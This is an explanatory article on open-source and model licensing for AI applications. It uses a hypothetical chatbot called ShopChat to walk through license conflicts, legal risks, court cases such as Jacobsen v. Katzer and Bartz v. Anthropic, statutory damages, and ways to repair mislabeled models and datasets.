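| erasing and sliders, on Stable Diffusion | MIT is accurate; link to the model's license | MIT is wrong for the weights; include the OpenRAIL license and pass on its restrictions | Allowed within the use restrictions, which the terms of service must include |
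| CleanS2S with Jina's model | Apache-2.0 is accurate for the code; keep the non-commercial notice | Non-commercial sharing only, with credit to Jina AI | Not allowed without a commercial license for the model |
| An application using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | The application's own license is accurate | Include the Apache-2.0 text and any notices; record the uncertainty about the datasets | No notice duty; the same uncertainty about the datasets |
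| An application using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | MIT is accurate for the code; link to both model licenses | Include both licenses and Meta's notice; display "Built with Llama" | Allowed under Meta's use policy with a license copy and "Built with Llama"; the largest companies may need a separate license |
| A product using Kimi K2.5, such as Composer 2 | MIT is accurate for the code; link to the model's license | Include the modified MIT license with its added sentence | Display "Kimi K2.5" above either threshold, unless Moonshot has agreed otherwise; Cursor relies on a partnership that Moonshot calls authorized |

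## What a project and its users risk

A wrong license label has no legal consequences until someone enforces a legal right. For ShopChat, that could be a dataset's owner, the base model's maker or a shop that relied on the label. Each has different rights against different people.

| Who claims | Against whom | Legal basis | Possible result | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the conversations, or the forum's users | The dataset's uploader, the fine-tuner, or anyone who copies weights containing the text | Copyright; contract if the person accepted terms | Damages, an injunction, removal of the files | A copyright exception applies, or the weights contain none of the text |
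| Base model's maker | The fine-tuner, the developer or a shop | Copyright, if it covers weights; contract with anyone who accepted the terms | Damages, an injunction, loss of the license | Copyright doesn't cover the weights, or there was no agreement |
| ShopChat's developer | Anyone who copies the code without its notice | Copyright | Damages or an injunction | The person copied no substantial part |
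| A shop | The developer, or a company that sold it ShopChat | Contract or misrepresentation | A refund or damages | The license disclaimed all warranties |
| Hugging Face or GitHub | The uploader | Terms of service | Removal of the files, a closed account | The uploader had the rights |

An injunction is a court order to stop doing something, such as distributing a model. Good faith is no defense to copyright infringement, though it can reduce the damages.

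Copyright owners can often get a file removed without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American platform can avoid paying damages for its users' uploads if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing a file after a valid complaint. The uploader can object, and the platform can then restore the file unless the owner sues. If Hugging Face removed ShopChat's model, new shops couldn't install the program because it downloads the weights from the model's page there. Shops with a saved copy could probably keep running the program, though they might not have permission to.

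### Jacobsen v. Katzer and missing notices

Robert Jacobsen managed JMRI, a group that writes free software for model railroads. The group published DecoderPro, a program that configures the chips in model trains, under the open-source Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of DecoderPro's files into a competing commercial program. The company left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the reference to the license, and didn't explain what it had changed.

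In 2007, the trial court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* treated Katzer's alleged violation of an open-source license as a possible breach of contract and refused to order him to stop while the case continued. Judge Hochberg (2008) wrote the appeals court's opinion overturning that decision, which distinguished covenants, which are promises, from conditions, which limit the permission itself. Someone who breaks a covenant still has a license and owes only contract damages, but someone who doesn't meet a condition has no license for that copying, so the copyright owner can sue for infringement.

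The Artistic License grants its rights "provided that" users meet its terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. Judge Hochberg also rejected the argument that free software gives its owner no economic interest to protect. Credits lead users back to the original project, where some of them become contributors.

The notice duties in MIT and Apache-2.0 also look like conditions, since MIT gives permission "subject to the following conditions" and Apache-2.0 uses "provided that". A ban on surveillance is less clearly a condition. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another federal appeals court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A company that uses a model for a forbidden purpose might therefore face only a contract claim.

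After Jacobsen won on appeal, the trial court again refused the injunction, according to Goodwin's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2010), a summary from an American law firm. In December 2009, the court ruled that Katzer had infringed Jacobsen's copyright. But Jacobsen couldn't claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss, because he hadn't registered the software before Katzer copied it. He could still seek actual damages, since there was evidence of what the contributors' work was worth.

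Katzer had also argued that copyright didn't protect the files because they were only data. The court found that the contributors had selected and arranged the data creatively enough for copyright to protect the files, which is encouraging for owners of carefully compiled datasets.

Removing credits can also violate a separate part of the DMCA. Proskauer's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2009) reports that the court found some elements of this claim proved but left Katzer's knowledge and intent for trial. Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't make them depend on copyright registration. A fine-tuner who deletes a model's copyright notice to hide its origin therefore risks much more than one who never received a notice.

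The case never reached trial. Under JMRI's *Settlement Agreement* (2010), Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 over 18 months and accepted a permanent injunction. JMRI's costs over six years were significantly higher. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer Settled* (2010), Meeker points out that the injunction would have been a stronger precedent if Jacobsen had won it in court.

### Entr'Ouvert v. Orange and the GPL

Entr'Ouvert, a French cooperative, wrote Lasso, a library that lets people log in once to use several websites. It offered Lasso for free under version 2 of the GPL and sold commercial licenses to companies that couldn't follow the GPL. The telecom company Orange modified Lasso and built it into an identity platform, which it sold to the French state for a public services website. Orange didn't provide Lasso's source code or put the platform under the GPL.

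Orange argued that it hadn't distributed Lasso, because the state used the software to run a website. In *Entre'Ouvert vs ORANGE* (2024), the Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this argument because Orange had sold and delivered the platform to the state. The same reasoning could apply to a contractor who installs ShopChat and its weights on a retailer's server, since the retailer receives a copy of the model even though its customers see only a website.

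On February 14, 2024, the court ordered Orange and a subsidiary to pay €800,000 in damages:

- €500,000 for Entr'Ouvert's economic loss, mainly license fees it should have received
- €150,000 for the profits Orange and its subsidiary made
- €150,000 for moral harm, partly because a source file credited only France Telecom, Orange's former name

They also had to pay €60,000 toward Entr'Ouvert's legal costs, and Entr'Ouvert kept €150,000 from a 2021 ruling that Orange had taken unfair advantage of its work.

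The court could base the loss on Entr'Ouvert's commercial prices. Its offers to Orange's predecessor had ranged from €80,000 for a license covering one processor to €3 million for one covering the whole company. A developer who publishes only under MIT has no such prices, so a court would find it harder to put a value on a missing notice. Orange also could not easily claim ignorance, because a 2005 proposal for the same government project recorded the need for a license that allowed proprietary use.

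Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024), published on a European Commission website, criticizes the court for saying that Orange should have licensed the whole platform for free, since the GPL lets people charge for software. Interoperable Europe still agrees that Orange infringed, because Orange had merged Lasso with its own code and supplied both under its own terms. Orange might have had a better defense if it had kept the programs separate and connected them only through their interfaces.

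The case started in 2011, and for years the French courts allowed only a contract claim. France's highest court changed that in 2022. It reasoned that a contract claim gave Entr'Ouvert weaker remedies, since contract damages are normally limited to losses the parties could foresee.

Violating a permissive license can have serious consequences too. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 Milan court ruling on the four-clause BSD license. The court held that a company's failure to follow the license ended it retroactively, so the company's commercial distribution was infringement.

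All of these cases involved ordinary software. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no similar lawsuit by a model maker, and whether copyright covers model weights remains unsettled. The cases are therefore a guide to what a court might do, but they don't establish that a model's use restrictions are enforceable.

### Books3 and the $1.5 billion settlement

The Books3 dataset contained the text of 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet it circulated under an MIT label, as Jewitt and colleagues report. A Danish group representing rights holders forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

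By then, many AI developers had copies of Books3. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded it in early 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). Anthropic later downloaded about seven million more pirated copies of books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

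The settlement is less closely connected to Books3 than Jewitt and colleagues suggest when they present it as a cost of that collection. Judge Alsup allowed a class action only for books from the other two collections. The law firm Benesch explains that Books3 had more incomplete files and less information for identifying titles and authors. The collections overlapped, however, and an expert who checked 82 popular titles found between 65 and 78 in each. Many authors with books in Books3 may therefore receive money for copies of their books that Anthropic got from the other two collections.

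Anthropic's liability came from acquiring and keeping pirated copies of books. Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) found the training itself to be fair use, but noted that the company kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and that buying copies later didn't remove its liability. The case wasn't about breaking an open license, so the settlement is a useful guide to the risk of using data from a bad source but gives almost no indication of what a project might have to pay for leaving out an MIT notice.

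Training a model on pirated books doesn't make everyone downstream liable for that copying. For a developer who only downloads the model, the remaining risks are that its weights contain parts of the books or that its publisher withdraws it.

The class covered far fewer works than there were pirated copies. The Association of American Publishers, in its *Reminder on Class Eligibility Requirements in Bartz v. Anthropic AI case*, warned that the court's criteria would exclude many works because each book needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), 482,460 works qualified for about $3,000 each before fees and costs, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750.

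The settlement covers Anthropic's past copying and training. Authors can still sue over past outputs that reproduce their books, or over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that three notices of appeal had arrived by September 2, two of them from law firms seeking fees. The third came from an author who objected to several terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books.

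### An example of statutory damages

Statutory damages in the United States normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. The owner can recover statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it.

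Suppose ShopChat's developer ships an installer with the model's weights inside. Users can get the model to output long passages from ten complaint-handling guides, each by a different author, and a court decides that shipping those passages in the weights was infringement. Four of the authors registered their guides in time.

| Court's finding | Award per guide | Total for four guides |
|---|---|---|
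| Innocent infringement, lowest award | $200 | $800 |
| Ordinary infringement, lowest award | $750 | $3,000 |
| Ordinary infringement, highest award | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Willful infringement, highest award | $150,000 | $600,000 |

The totals are the same whether ten shops or 10,000 install the program, because the court counts works rather than copies. The other six authors can seek only their actual losses and the developer's profits from the infringement, which may be very small for a free program. If one company owned all ten guides and had published them as a single collection, the court would probably count them as one work.

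A copyright notice can also affect the award, because someone who had access to a published copy with a proper notice generally can't argue for a lower award by claiming to have infringed innocently. Few models and datasets on Hugging Face have notices, so many developers could still make that argument. It becomes much weaker once an author complains, and a developer who then keeps shipping the same weights risks a finding of willful infringement.

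### Losing the license and getting it back

Some licenses give people a chance to fix a violation, while others end immediately.

| License | What happens after a violation | Chance to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | No termination clause, but copying without the notices may be outside the license | None stated |
| Apache-2.0 | The same, plus loss of patent rights for bringing certain patent suits | None stated |
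| GPL version 2 | The license ends automatically | None stated |
| GPL version 3 | The license ends automatically | First-time violators keep it if they fix the problem within 30 days of the owner's notice |
| Creative Commons 4.0 | The license ends automatically | It returns if the user fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta can end the license, and the user must then delete the model | None stated |

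Version 3 of the GPL also restores the license if the violator stops and the owner doesn't complain within 60 days. People who received the program from the violator keep their own licenses as long as they follow the terms.

Stable Diffusion's OpenRAIL-M license reserves the owner's right to restrict forbidden uses remotely. This is easy when the owner runs the model on its own servers, but much harder when a user has downloaded the weights and runs them offline.

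### Why the cost often falls downstream

The fine-tuner who labeled ShopChat's model Apache-2.0 benefits because companies are more willing to try a model with a familiar permissive license. If the label is wrong, the people who build on the model can bear much of the cost. Because MIT and Apache-2.0 disclaim warranties, ShopChat's developer would struggle to recover money from the fine-tuner, as would the shops from the developer.

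If a consultant installs ShopChat for a fee and promises in the contract that commercial use is allowed, the shop can hold the consultant to that promise. Apache-2.0 lets distributors offer a warranty, but only on their own behalf, and they must cover any claims against the original contributors that result from it. Consumer protection law may also limit what a seller can disclaim.

License checks take so much time because every user has to repeat them. In Kim and colleagues' test, lawyers needed about 40 minutes to trace one dataset. At that rate, the 21 datasets behind all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would take 14 hours. If the developers of all 1,656 applications known to use the model each did this check, they would spend more than 23,000 hours in total. The model's publisher could do the check once and share the results, but it would be doing all the work while everyone else benefited.

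Few small developers will spend 14 hours investigating a free component that seems to work. That is reasonable for each of them, but as a result nobody may notice a false license label until the model is in hundreds of products.

### What indemnities leave out

Some companies that sell access to AI models offer paying customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses from a legal claim. These indemnities often apply to copyright claims over the model's output. A business using a hosted model may therefore have protection that ShopChat's developer lacks.

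These promises usually have exclusions. Common ones cover:

- free or experimental services
- material the customer supplied, including data for fine-tuning
- models the customer modified, or combined with other products when the combination caused the claim
- output the customer knew was likely to infringe, or produced after turning off safety filters

An indemnity for a hosted model's output won't normally cover a dispute over a different model that the customer downloaded from Hugging Face. It may also exclude fines or cap the payout. A company fine-tuning a hosted model on the customer-service conversations should expect to bear the risk from that dataset on its own.

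Some model licenses require users to indemnify the developer. Under the Llama 3.1 license, anyone who uses or distributes the model must cover Meta for third-party claims arising from that use or distribution. Meta does not promise in return that the model is free of claims, so a small company that ships Llama could face a legal bill it can't afford.

### When someone buys the company

License problems often come up when a company is for sale. The buyer usually asks the seller to list its open-source components and promise that it has the rights to everything in the product. The buyer may also scan the code, but an ordinary scan can miss the model, as it would with ShopChat. The seller may then sign a promise that isn't true.

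If the buyer finds the license conflict before the deal closes, it can lower the price, hold back part of the payment or require the seller to replace the model. If it finds the conflict afterward, it may have a contract claim against the seller. For a startup whose main product depends on one non-commercial model, either outcome could cost far more than a court would award the model's owner.

An acquisition can also create a license conflict. A small startup that uses Devstral 2 lawfully can lose that permission when a company above the license's revenue limit buys the startup. A buyer that was above Llama's user threshold when Meta released the model also needs a separate license from Meta.

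### Which consequences are likely

The most likely consequence for a small open-source project is a request to correct a label or add a notice. Developers fixed most of the conflicts they confirmed to Wang and colleagues. A project may also be criticized publicly, as Cursor was after it left Kimi out of its launch post. Fixing a missing notice early is easy, and most owners have little reason to sue someone who does.

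Having to change models is less common but can be expensive. The developer may need to rewrite prompts, rerun every test and explain to customers why the answers changed. Replacing an embedding model like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also means processing every stored document again, because the new model's embeddings aren't comparable with the old ones.

A lawsuit over license terms is much less likely, partly because it can cost more than it brings in. Jacobsen sued Katzer, who sold a competing program, and Entr'Ouvert sued Orange, which had received a price for a license but didn't buy it. Both cases took years, and both were against companies that had used the plaintiff's work in products. A hobbyist who forgets to include the Apache license text is in a very different position from a company that sells a model under MIT after the model's maker has refused permission.

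The largest awards are more plausible when a company copies many registered works from a source it knows is unlawful. ShopChat's developer, who downloaded one model and none of its training data, is far from that situation. The fine-tuner, who copied the forum posts without checking whether their authors had agreed, is closer to it. However, anyone could read those posts for free, and few of their authors are likely to have registered them.

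## Repairing a conflict

The cheapest repair for a license conflict is to correct the documentation, and the most expensive is to train a new model. The right choice depends on the problem. Adding a text file can supply a missing notice, but it can't grant permission that a dataset's owner has refused.

| Remedy, cheapest first | What it fixes | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Restore missing notices | Unmet notice duties | A lack of permission upstream |
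| List code, weights and data separately | A label that seems to cover too much | The upstream terms themselves |
| Pass on use restrictions | A missed OpenRAIL or Llama duty | The ban on those uses |
| Stop bundling the weights | Duties that start with distribution | Limits on using the model |
| Change the application's license | Conflicts with copyleft code | Limits on using the model |
| Get permission | Whatever the owner agrees to | Other owners' rights |
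| Replace the model | The old model's terms | Copies already released |
| Retrain on other data | Problems with the old data | The base model's terms |

### Correcting the documentation

If a model's page has no license text or copyright notice, the original project may have both. The photo program krites downloads a Hugging Face copy of an MIT-licensed model, and that copy comes without a license file. PHP Boy Scout found another copy of the model under version 3 of the GPL. The krites notice file warns against using either copy because only the original has clear MIT terms.

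When nobody has named a copyright holder, the developer shouldn't invent one. They can include the standard license text, link to the exact version of the model and state that its publisher gave no copyright notice.

The next remedy is to list the licenses separately. ShopChat's README could have a section like this:

```
Licenses

Code: MIT (see LICENSE). This covers only the code in this repository.

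Model: shop-helper, revision 8c41d0e, which the program downloads
from Hugging Face.
- Fine-tuner's changes: Apache-2.0
- Base model: its maker's own license, which forbids some uses
  (see licenses/base-model.txt)

Training data: not in this repository. The model card lists two datasets.
- Customer-service conversations: CC BY-NC 4.0
- Forum questions and answers: no license found on December 1, 2026
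We don't know whether these terms limit commercial use of the model.
```

This makes the MIT label accurate and gives shops the information they need to decide whether to use the model, but it doesn't make commercial use safer.

Licensing components separately can also work when no single license would. In their permissive-washing audit, Jewitt and colleagues describe an MIT application that uses an OpenRAIL-M model trained on CC BY-NC-SA data. They conclude that no single license can satisfy all three sets of terms. CC BY-NC-SA prohibits adding restrictions to an adaptation, while OpenRAIL-M requires its use restrictions to stay with the model. The application's code can still be under MIT if the README lists the model's license separately. But if a court treated the model as an adaptation of the data, the model's publisher couldn't satisfy both CC BY-NC-SA and OpenRAIL-M.

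A link at the bottom of a web page may not be enough to pass on use restrictions. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are often skeptical of linked terms that users had no real notice of. It is safer to display the restrictions when the program first runs and ask the user to accept them. The screen should make clear that the restrictions apply to the model, not the code, because the code's MIT license has no such limits.

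### Taking the weights out of the package

If an installer or container image includes the weights, the developer can remove them and have the program download them from the publisher's page. New copies of the package then don't trigger the duties that come with distributing the model. Old installers and images still contain the weights, so the developer should replace or delete those.

The program then depends on the publisher keeping the model online, and moving the weights to the developer's own server would bring back the distribution duties. This remedy also doesn't help with a non-commercial license, which applies regardless of where the model comes from.

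### Changing the application's license

Relicensing the program can fix a conflict with copyleft code, such as a GPL library inside an MIT program. The developer can relicense only code that they own or have permission to relicense, and people who already received the program under MIT keep their rights in that version.

Choosing an unusual license can put off contributors. In July 2023, Hugging Face put text-generation-inference, its software for running language models on servers, under a custom license to stop larger companies from copying its paid cloud services. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Hugging Face said the experiment hadn't worked. It said the license had brought in no extra business by itself, and the legal uncertainty had made outside contributions harder.

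LicenseRec, the license checker that Jewitt and colleagues built, can also recommend a new license. For each upstream component $u$, it looks up $A(u)$, the set of licenses that the component allows for the finished work. It then keeps only the licenses that appear in every set:

$$L = \bigcap_{u \in U} A(u)$$

Here $U$ is the set of upstream components and $L$ is the list of possible licenses. Suppose a developer combines a code library under Apache-2.0, another under version 3 of the GPL, and help pages translated from a CC BY-SA 4.0 original. This simplified table shows some of the licenses each component allows:

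| Component | Licenses allowed for the finished work |
|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 library | MIT, Apache-2.0, GPLv3, AGPLv3 |
| GPLv3 library | GPLv3, AGPLv3 |
| Translated CC BY-SA 4.0 help pages | CC BY-SA 4.0, GPLv3 |

Only GPLv3 is in all three rows, so it is the only choice. If the help pages were under CC BY-NC instead, no license would work, because the GPL lets everyone sell the program, which CC BY-NC forbids.

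If LicenseRec finds no suitable license, it stops. Otherwise it keeps only the licenses on a list of acceptable ones, which the user can change, and drops older Creative Commons versions when version 4.0 is available. It ranks the rest by how often real projects use them and recommends up to five in each category.

Jewitt and colleagues call a conflict fixable if LicenseRec can recommend at least one compatible license for the downstream component. By this measure, 78.0% of the conflicts between datasets and models were fixable, as were 86.4% of those between models and GitHub repositories.

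The paper also describes 14.2% of the dataset-to-model conflicts as unresolvable. These and the fixable conflicts add up to 92.2% of the 13,921 total. The remaining 7.8%, about 1,100 conflicts, are in neither group, possibly because LicenseRec lacked a rule for them.

The share of applications that need a new license may be lower than 86.4%, because many of these repositories may contain only code and could keep their current license.

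### Why a new license can't make a non-commercial model commercial

Jewitt and colleagues give a model trained on non-commercial data as an example of a conflict that can't be resolved. In their view, relicensing the model wouldn't help, and every application that used it would have the same problem.

The reported figures suggest that LicenseRec counts some conflicts involving non-commercial data as fixable. Nearly 5,000 dataset-to-model conflicts involved such data, but only about 3,060 conflicts of any kind had no recommended license. LicenseRec must therefore have found a license for at least 1,900 of the non-commercial cases. It probably recommended a non-commercial license for the model, which would make the model's label match the dataset's.

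In the case of CleanS2S and Jina's model, for example, matching labels can warn users about the restriction, but they don't give anyone permission to use the model commercially.

A developer who needs commercial rights has to get permission or use something else. (This assumes that the non-commercial term applies to the model and not only to its training data.)

### Asking the owner

A request for permission should go to whoever owns the rights, who may not be the person who uploaded the file. It should name the exact version of the model or dataset, describe the intended use, and ask whether the permission covers the application's users. A private license that lets ShopChat's developer use the model commercially may not let the shops do so. For an open-source project, it's better if the owner publishes the new terms on the model's page, where everyone can rely on them.

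No single person can give permission for ShopChat's forum dataset, because many people wrote the posts. The developer could ask the base model's maker for different terms and the owner of the conversations for a commercial license, but agreement from one wouldn't bind the other.

Even a simple question can lead to clearer terms. The Chinese company MiniMax requires written permission for commercial use of its M2.7 model. In a discussion titled *license* on the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether this applied to using M2.7 to write code for a commercial application. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a blog post by Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that a MiniMax employee said developers could run the model themselves for coding at no charge. MiniMax then added a clause on free uses to the license. The post also reports that Ollama, which offers tools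 for running models, got a commercial license before selling cloud access to M2.7.

Many questions take much longer to settle. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled license discussions about the projects, models and datasets in their study. After they removed irrelevant GitHub issues, 337 GitHub issues and 255 Hugging Face discussions remained. Of these, 84% were about adding or updating a license, and only about 5% were about license conflicts or compatibility.

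| | GitHub issues | Model discussions | Dataset discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number studied | 337 | 171 | 84 |
| About adding or updating a license | 88% | 76% | 87% |
| Closed within a day | 61% | 30% | 27% |
| Closed within 30 days | 81% | 46% | 48% |
| Still open | 12% | 50% | 40% |

Half of the model discussions that closed did so within about 12 hours. Of the 92 still open after 30 days, only seven closed later. Planning a release around the model publisher's answer to a license question is therefore risky once a month has passed without one.

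These numbers are only a rough guide to response times. A publisher can answer a question without closing the discussion, or close it without giving permission, and some of the open discussions may have been recent. But the results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, who reported 60 conflicts themselves and got no response to 40.

It makes sense to look for an existing discussion before starting a new one, since half of the sampled model discussions began within about two months of the model's creation. The developer can then set a deadline for a reply, perhaps 30 days, and test a replacement while waiting. A lack of reply isn't permission, so the project's record should keep the stricter terms until the owner replies.

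### Replacing the model

Developers can choose from many permissively licensed models. Chae and colleagues found that 307 (61.4%) of the 500 most-downloaded models they checked in January 2026 had permissive licenses, mostly Apache-2.0. This count uses the models' stated licenses, so a developer still needs to trace a replacement's base model and training data.

A replacement may also have a use policy that its model card doesn't mention. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, and most are under Apache-2.0, but Alibaba publishes a separate usage policy for them on its website. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache-2.0 grants rights too broad to allow extra limits on use. That is a good argument for someone who received the model under Apache-2.0 and never agreed to the policy. A company that also has an account with Alibaba should check what it accepted there.

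Wang and colleagues warn that replacing a model or dataset is often impractical because the rest of the system depends on it. Replacement is most likely to be impractical when a company has fine-tuned the model or adjusted hundreds of prompts to suit it. It is easier when the model does one small job, such as the eye check in krites, where Google's MediaPipe FaceMesh replaced the original model.

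Some of this work is automatic for ordinary software packages. An older, unrelated tool also called LicenseRec searches for a set of packages with compatible licenses, and can suggest replacing a package, changing its version or removing it. Two versions of a code library often do the same job, so a developer can check the new one with existing tests. But when a developer replaces a language model, someone has to judge whether the new answers are good enough, because the new model may answer the same customer differently.

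ShopChat's developer could start by trying a general model under Apache-2.0 without fine-tuning. If it answers questions about deliveries and returns well enough, the developer can drop the old base model, along with its restrictions, and both problematic datasets. They would then need to retest the program and withdraw any packages that contain the old weights.

### Retraining on other data

If no existing model works well enough, someone can train a new one. ShopChat's fine-tuner could start again from the original base model, or from one with simpler license terms, and fine-tune it on different conversations. They wouldn't have to repeat the expensive training of the base model.

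The fine-tuner needs to start again from a copy of the base model that has never been trained on the disputed datasets. Training the existing fine-tuned model on new data isn't enough, because its weights still reflect the old data and may contain parts of it.

The fine-tuner could pay people to write new conversations, or get shops' permission to use real ones with customers' personal details removed. They could also generate conversations with a model whose terms allow training on its output. The fine-tuner should keep the contracts and licenses, because someone using the new model will have the same questions about its data.

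Retraining doesn't change the base model's license, reveal data that its maker never disclosed, or undo any earlier infringement. The fine-tuner should still tell users of the old model that a replacement is available, and delete the forum posts if they had no right to copy them.

### Checking each release

A repaired project can develop a new conflict when someone adds a model or a publisher changes a license. MiniMax's page includes ready-made code for loading M2.7 that doesn't specify a version, so a developer who copies it may get different files from one month to the next.

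A script can catch most of these changes before each release:

1. Give every model call a fixed version, as in `from_pretrained("owner/model", revision="commit ID")`. The commit ID identifies one exact set of files.
2. Keep a list of approved models. For each one, record the commit ID, license label, base model, datasets and a hash of every license file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes when the file does.
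3. Search the application's code and settings for models. Stop the release if a model or version isn't on the approved list.
4. Read each model's current page. Stop if the label, base model, datasets or license files differ from the record.
5. Search the finished package for weights, which often have names ending in `.safetensors` or `.gguf`. Stop if it contains weights that nobody approved, or lacks a notice that it needs.

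When the script stops a release, a person reads the new terms and decides whether to approve them. The record should include a copy of the license that came with the version the project uses, since a newer license may not apply to it. The script can miss model names that the program builds at runtime, so someone should occasionally check what the program actually downloads.

The script has to compare license files as well as labels. On MiniMax's page for M2.7, one user complained that the model's "Modified-MIT" tag was confusing because the license restricts commercial use. ScanCode's license catalogue lists M2.7's license as the *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* and categorizes it as "Non-Commercial", but it categorizes Kimi K2's "Modified MIT" license as "Permissive". A company that switched from Kimi K2 to M2.7 because the labels looked alike could lose its right to use the model commercially.

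### What publishers and platforms could do

Some repairs take much less work if the publisher makes them. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache-2.0 label but no full license text. In their permissive-washing audit, Jewitt and colleagues linked the model to 907 applications. If its publisher added the license text, anyone distributing the model could copy that text.

Publishers could also fill in the `datasets` field and record each dataset's license. In their study of license laundering, Jewitt and colleagues argue that this needs "no new infrastructure", only better documentation. That is true for a fine-tuner who used two datasets, but a company that trained on thousands of sources has more work to do and may worry that disclosing them will attract lawsuits.

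Chae and colleagues consider the objection that required disclosures are expensive and may hide the most useful information among less important details. They reply that developers who use models can understand technical information better than ordinary consumers can, but they still favor limiting the detail publishers must provide. For license checks, disclosing the base model, the datasets and their licenses would be a good start.

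An owner who wants people to follow a model's restrictions can require them to accept the terms before downloading it. Jewitt and colleagues recommend this kind of access control, or a contract, because later license labels often omit the restrictions. But requiring acceptance turns some users away, and it doesn't stop someone from uploading a copy without the requirement.

Hugging Face could warn uploaders when a fine-tuned model has a more permissive license than its base model. Han and colleagues have already built a system that does much of this with existing metadata. For one descendant of Llama 3, it reports "Inherited restrictive terms from meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B (llama3)". It can also show the chain of models between the two, so a user can find where the restriction was lost.

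Han and colleagues ran their checks on more than 900,000 models, so computing cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for Hugging Face. False alarms could be a bigger problem, since staff would have to deal with complaints and uploaders might start ignoring the warnings. Hugging Face could limit false alarms by starting with fine-tuned models that are labeled with a permissive license but built on a base model with a restrictive one. Warnings about training data would be harder to justify while courts disagree about how far a dataset's terms reach.

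GitHub could show the licenses of the models that a repository loads. It would first have to find the models in the code, then get their current licenses from Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues want both platforms to display upstream licenses and warn about conflicts. They also want researchers to build tools that fill in AI bills of materials automatically.

Chae and colleagues suggest digitally signed model cards and software that carries a model's history over to each new version. A signature could show who wrote a card and whether anyone had changed it since, but a fine-tuner could still sign a card that lists the wrong license.
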